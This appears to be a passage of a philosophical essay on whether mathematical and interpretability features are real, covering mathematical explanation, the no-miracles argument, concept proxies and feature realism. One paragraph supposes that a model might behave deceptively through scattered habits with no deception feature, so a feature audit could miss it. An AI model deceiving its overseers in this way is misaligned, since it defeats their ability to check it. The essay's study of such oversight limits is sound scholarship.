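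These arguments are strong against the claim that more unification always means a better explanation. They are weaker against Baker's point about coincidence, which concerns cases where the thing to be explained is shared. The rug is irrelevant to why this mattress sags, but if we ask why the mattress and the rug both wear unevenly, two unrelated explanations would leave something out. Knowles allows that such cases may be some evidence that mathematics explains physical things, since the mattress and the rug seem to have nothing physical in common.

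### Abstract features of physical things

McCullough-Benner argues that such cases can share something abstract that is still physical. He starts from how scientists apply one equation to different systems. A weight bouncing on a spring, with friction, obeys

m × x″ + c × x′ + k × x = 0

Here x is the weight's displacement, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The weight's mass is m, the strength of the friction is c and the stiffness of the spring is k. The equation also describes some electrical circuits if x stands for charge, m for inductance, c for resistance and k for the inverse of capacitance. If we let the meanings of the symbols vary, we have what he calls a representation schema, a family of descriptions with the same form. Scientists can learn what springs and circuits have in common by reasoning about the whole family.

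In both the cicada and bicycle cases, two things go through cycles measured in some unit, the cycles have limits on their length, and it is best for them to coincide as seldom as possible. Certain steps of mathematical reasoning, with the symbols given a physical meaning, must also lead from truths about each system to other truths about it. These shared features explain why some periods and gears are better than others. Words like "prime" help us choose the right steps, but McCullough-Benner says we can use them without believing in prime numbers. The reasoning would still give correct results about insects and tyres if there were no numbers.

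On this account, mathematics does more than Knowles and Saatsi allow, because it lets us identify general features that may be very hard to describe otherwise. The account also explains scope and topic generality without a list. Baker had anticipated such a proposal and objected that the instances of a schema would remain separate facts, so the explanation would lack depth. McCullough-Benner replies that the instances share the abstract features and that physical systems actually have these features, whereas it is unclear how a fact about abstract objects could affect an insect.

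The remaining disagreement is about what to call these features. Baker's structural facts and McCullough-Benner's abstract features play much the same role, and both go beyond the details of any one system. Some platonists think that numbers are structures that physical things can have, and McCullough-Benner does not try to refute them. He argues only that someone who doesn't already hold such a view has no reason to call the features mathematical. Explanations become more general by degrees, and nobody has shown why they should at some point stop being about physical things and start being about numbers.

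## Are features real parts of how a model works, or useful descriptions?

Interpretability researchers use features to explain a trained network's behaviour, but they disagree about whether features are real parts of its computation. Some think the network actually computes with features, and that a good enough method can uncover them. Others regard features as convenient descriptions of a computation that may work quite differently. Many accept that some features are real but doubt that a network consists entirely of features.

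### The Explanatory View

Early papers often assumed that features are real parts of a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that a feature might be any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It counted "cat" and "car" as features, but "cat + car" as a mixture of two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defined features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which we cannot break into simpler factors, and compared them to the cells of an organism. Sparse-autoencoder latents are rarely guaranteed to be fundamental in this sense, since a different dictionary may divide the same activations differently.

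Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most explicit recent defence of realism, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They contrast a network with an oracle, whose predictions we can trust only because of its record. On their Explanatory View, a network also contains an implicit explanation of its predictions, because it can do well on new data only by learning regularities. For example, we can replace thousands of measurements of an ideal pendulum with an equation and a starting position. A network that generalises must have found comparable structure in its training data.

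Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures, and argue that each network has only one. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful if it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. Suppose a network multiplies numbers by six. One explanation is that it doubles the number and then triples the result, and another is that it triples first. Given 5, both explanations predict an output of 30, but the first predicts 10 at the middle step and the second predicts 15.

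To check the middle step, we have to know how activations translate into numbers. If we can rescale them freely, the same activation can stand for 10 or 15, and both explanations fit. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible translations covers a much more general version of this problem. An explanation's faithfulness is therefore well defined only once we limit the translations we allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to cite real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a causal chain but fails because there is no aether. They acknowledge that no obvious test shows whether a feature is real in this sense. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they observe, and defend them with an argument philosophers have used for such particles.

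### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. For instance, satellite navigation depends on accurate predictions that engineers make using relativity, which is a reason to think relativity is roughly right. Realists conclude that the unseen things our best theories describe probably exist.

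Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no miracles argument twice. They first argue that networks could hardly predict new data so well unless their representations corresponded, at least roughly, to things in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations pass causal tests for being representations, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as variables in the network's computation. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend something like the first step in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, but they argue only that if the standard argument is sound, so is a version for AI systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures.

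The first step gives little support to any particular feature. A network with separate detectors for all the common kinds of harm would correctly refuse most new requests even without a general representation of harm, so its success would not be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

The second step depends on how many wrong explanations researchers try. Suppose they test 1,000 explanations, 10 of which are approximately faithful. If 95% of the faithful explanations and 5% of the others pass, about 9.5 faithful and 49.5 unfaithful ones will pass, so a passing explanation has a 16% chance of being faithful. If only 0.1% of the unfaithful ones passed, the chance would be about 91%. An early formal version of the no-miracles argument ignored how common true explanations are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.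 Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a later version that avoids it, but interpretability researchers still need to know how easily a wrong explanation could pass their tests, especially when they have searched through thousands of latents.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network computes everything by manipulating directions in activation space, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, and developers could make the model safe by checking every entry.

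Smith accepted that networks represent many properties as directions. But finding many examples doesn't show that a network represents everything this way. And even if a network did compute entirely with directions, those directions might make no sense to people.

A counter in a computer program illustrates the problem with the second claim. A program that repeats an instruction ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not stand for anything in its input or output. We can understand the counter only by knowing how the program uses it. Smith borrowed Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use, and argued that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In small models, he had seen latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts with the highest activations suggested something narrower. Labels based on those texts would have missed what the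 latents did in the sentences he was studying.

Smith also argued that a feature often postpones an explanation. If we ask how a network recognises Arabic and learn that it has an Arabic feature, we know something about where it stores the answer, but not whether it detects only Arabic letters or also uses grammar. If a network could understand a concept only by activating a feature for it, we would next have to ask how the feature understands the concept, and so on without end.

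This regress stops only if some parts of the network operate without representing what they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might select one move over another because its search found better positions after the first. It must record the selected move at some point, but it may not represent the reason for selecting it. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal.

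This is a serious objection to relying on a catalogue of features for safety, because a model might behave deceptively as a result of many separate habits, with no part that represents deception. Researchers who searched every feature and found none for deception could not conclude that the model was honest. But the objection does not count against features that researchers have already found and tested.

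Smith later said he should have been more confident that the strong feature hypothesis was wrong. He now thinks the regress was probably always enough to refute any version in which each feature has one understandable meaning. He is still sceptical that directions are a network's main units, whatever they mean, but finds that view easier to defend. He regards sparse autoencoders as useful for exploring a model rather than for finding its true variables.

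The regress may be less damaging than he suggests, because it ends if each stage is simpler than the one it explains. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers traced a feature for making a bomb back to the words "make" and "bomb". Naming the feature does not explain how the model recognises such requests, but the feature could still have a single meaning.

### Concepts and their substitutes

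Even if a network has well-defined features, they may not correspond to human concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions.

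He found that the evidence for single units in image classifiers was weak on both counts. His main example was network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region where people have marked a concept, and divides their overlap by the total area they cover. A score of 4% was enough to link a unit to a concept. If each region covers 100 pixels, they need to share only about eight. The best published example scored only 30%, or about 46 shared pixels. One network had up to 37 units linked to "airplane". In later experiments, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, although one class lost 50%.

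Freiesleben concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans don't use, but that individual units probably don't represent the human ones. His examples came mostly from image classifiers. Researchers who study language models now look for directions that combine many neurons, but his two conditions still apply. The features that Marks and colleagues removed from their biography classifier meet the second condition as a group. The harmful-request features in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet it only partly, because the model still gave a safety notice without them.

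A network may also have what Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls a functional concept proxy, which serves many of the functions of a concept without being one. Boge adopts a modest account of concepts, on which an animal with a concept can combine it with others in new ways and use it when the thing itself is absent. For example, a dog may treat a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog only as a threat. It then seems to apply one concept of threat to different animals. A proxy gives a network the same ability as the concept would in many situations, but its failures in others show that it isn't the concept.

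A "harmful request" feature that usually detects harmful requests, but is also active on innocent questions with alarming words, might be a proxy for harm. It would be a real part of the network that affects refusals, and its label would describe most of what it does. But we could not rely on it in every case where we would rely on a person who understood harm.

Boge also worries that a network might succeed because it has found a genuine pattern for which humans have no concept. Researchers could then describe the network's feature only by listing cases, and might wrongly conclude that the cases had nothing in common. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for networks that succeed by exploiting accidental cues.

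Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that a model might use concepts people could never understand, even with help, which they call alien concepts. Their principle of explanatory optimism is that most of what matters in a network's behaviour is understandable to humans. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true, but they present it as a conjecture and leave the arguments for it to future work. So even if every network contains an ur-explanation, people may not be able to understand it.

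### What fixes the content of a feature

Williams and colleagues note that when we explain a network by its features, we treat those features as representations, which are internal parts whose function is to carry information about something external and so guide behaviour. A realist about features therefore has to explain what makes a feature represent one thing rather than another.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, approach this question through Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a mental state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the state represents dogs, and the person has mistaken the horse for one. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, the person made no mistake. We therefore can't determine from correlation alone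 which content is correct.

Landau and Keren direct this argument at the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that large models come to represent inputs similarly because they all approximate one underlying reality. The main evidence is that better models agree more closely about which inputs resemble one another. Landau and Keren reply that such agreement does not show what the models represent. They also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement, and that many of the reported effects disappeared after controlling for this. The reply applies to individual features too. Two models trained to refuse the same kinds of request might learn the same list of subjects, so finding the same feature in both would not show that it represents harm in general.

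Landau and Keren recommend looking at function. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from the history that made it useful. A standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance. Its internal states would work like ours but have no such history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that these states could acquire content as Swampman learned from success and failure. A trained network could then have representations too, although it never evolved. On this approach, a state's content also depends partly on how later parts of the network use it.

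How the model later uses the "harmful request" unit can rule out some interpretations of what it represents. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction affected more than refusal, so "request to refuse" would not describe it.

It is harder to use a unit's function to tell whether it represents harm in general or only particular kinds of harm. Suppose training preserved the unit because it helped the model refuse harmful requests, and all of those requests concerned weapons, fraud or poisoning. We could say that its function is to indicate harm or to indicate those three subjects. The unit would have been equally useful in training either way, so we can't use its training history to choose between these descriptions unless training also included harmless requests about the same subjects or harmful requests about others.

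### Ontological faithfulness and instrumental adequacy

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging an explanation. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it correctly describes the parts and mechanisms that produce a behaviour, and instrumentally adequate if it is useful for some purpose, such as predicting or controlling that behaviour. A "deception feature" that researchers can use to predict and reduce deception is instrumentally adequate, but it is ontologically faithful only if it corresponds to something the model computes with. Joshi and colleagues think much interpretability research implies that its explanations are faithful when it has shown only that they are adequate.

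Someone could be satisfied with a description of features that predicts a model's behavior correctly, without believing the features are real parts of the model. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that scientists can accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly, without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. His view, constructive empiricism, does not fit neural networks neatly, because researchers can read every activation exactly. A feature's direction is not hidden in the way an electron is, but researchers cannot read off whether the network uses that direction as a unit or what it stands for.

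Structuralism falls between these standards. Structuralists think we can know the relations in a system even when several descriptions of its parts are equally good. For example, we can describe the same point on a map by its distances east and north of the centre, or by its distance and bearing from the centre. If two dictionaries divide one part of activation space into different latents, a structuralist could treat that part of the space as real and the latents as coordinates for it. Joshi and colleagues favour this reading of identification results.

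The choice between faithfulness and adequacy matters less in practice when a feature has to work in many circumstances. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should measure progress by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. A developer who wants an alarm to work on new kinds of harm therefore has to know what it responds to, even if the developer does not care whether features are real.

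### An indispensability argument for features

There does not appear to be a published argument for features modelled on the one for numbers, but we can reconstruct one from Baker's version:

1. We ought to believe in anything that has an indispensable explanatory role in our best explanations of a network's behaviour.
2. Features such as "harmful request" have such a role.
3. So we ought to believe in features such as "harmful request".

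Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is similar, but it starts from successful prediction, whereas this one starts from the part that features play in explanations.

In one sense, features are much easier to do without than numbers. Field had to work out how to restate physics without numbers, and he managed it for only one theory of gravity, whereas anyone with a network's weights can already calculate every output without mentioning features. Premise 2 must therefore mean that the explanation would be worse without features. For explaining why a model refuses many different requests, a full trace of the computation would certainly be worse than an account that mentions features.

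We could instead replace the feature with a list of the requests that activate it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens, far too many for anyone to list. But the number of requests up to any fixed length is finite, so a complete list exists in principle, like Knowles and Saatsi's list for dividing ideas. They would argue that a general description improves on such a list only by being easier to grasp.

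However, their list differs from ours because we already know whether someone can divide any given number of ideas by three, but we do not know which untested requests will activate the unit. For example, the label "harmful request" and a list of three subjects make different predictions about the phone-tracking request. So while most cases are untested, the label adds a prediction that may be false, as well as being easier to grasp.

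If we had a complete list of the requests that activate the unit, the label would add no information about what activates it. But we still couldn't predict from the list what the model would do if we switched the unit off. For that, we would have to mention the unit or describe the same part of the computation in more detail. Mentioning the unit therefore adds information about what refusal depends on, even when its label is only a convenience.

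Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress what we observe in a way that helps us understand it. A realist might therefore argue that a short label is better than a list because it has found real structure. But which description is shorter can depend on how much data we have. Suppose the label correctly predicts the unit's activity on 95% of requests, while a long list of subjects does so on 99%. The minimum number of bits needed to record the exceptions is approximately:

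| Requests | Exceptions to the label | Exceptions to the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 286 bits | 81 bits | 205 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,864 bits | 808 bits | 2,056 bits |

If the list takes 1,000 bits more to state than the label, the label gives the shorter total description of 1,000 requests, but the list gives the shorter description of 10,000, even though the unit is the same. A short description therefore doesn't settle whether the cases share a property.

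Premise 1 also depends on what makes an explanation the best. In *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate*, Votsis explains that realists think simpler or more explanatory models are more likely to be true, while their opponents regard these virtues as practical advantages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation of a network depends partly on the recipient's concepts and goals. A feature could then be indispensable to one researcher's best explanation and absent from another's, even though whether the network has the feature cannot depend on the researcher.

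A realist could avoid this difficulty by judging an explanation only on the information it gives about what the behaviour depends on, not on its convenience. Premise 1 would then be more plausible. But to establish premise 2, researchers would have to show that the label "harmful request" gives correct information about what the behaviour depends on, including for requests they had not yet examined. This would require the same experiments as before, so the indispensability argument would not save them any work.

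Researchers can change the activation along a direction and observe the effect, but nobody can change the number 13 to see what happens to cicadas with 13-year life cycles. A platonist therefore has to argue indirectly that numbers exist. Researchers don't need to argue that a direction exists, because every direction in activation space does, including one chosen at random.

Steering alone does not show whether the network uses a direction. Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for effects that carry over to new kinds of input, are specific to the concept, and combine as expected with the rest of the computation. If a direction passed such tests, we would have good reason to call it a real part of how the model works.

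We could still be wrong about a real feature's label. As in the toy example with three detectors, two units could have the same effect on refusal even though one responds to harm in general and the other only to a list of subjects. Both units would be real, but "harmful request" would be the right label only for the first.
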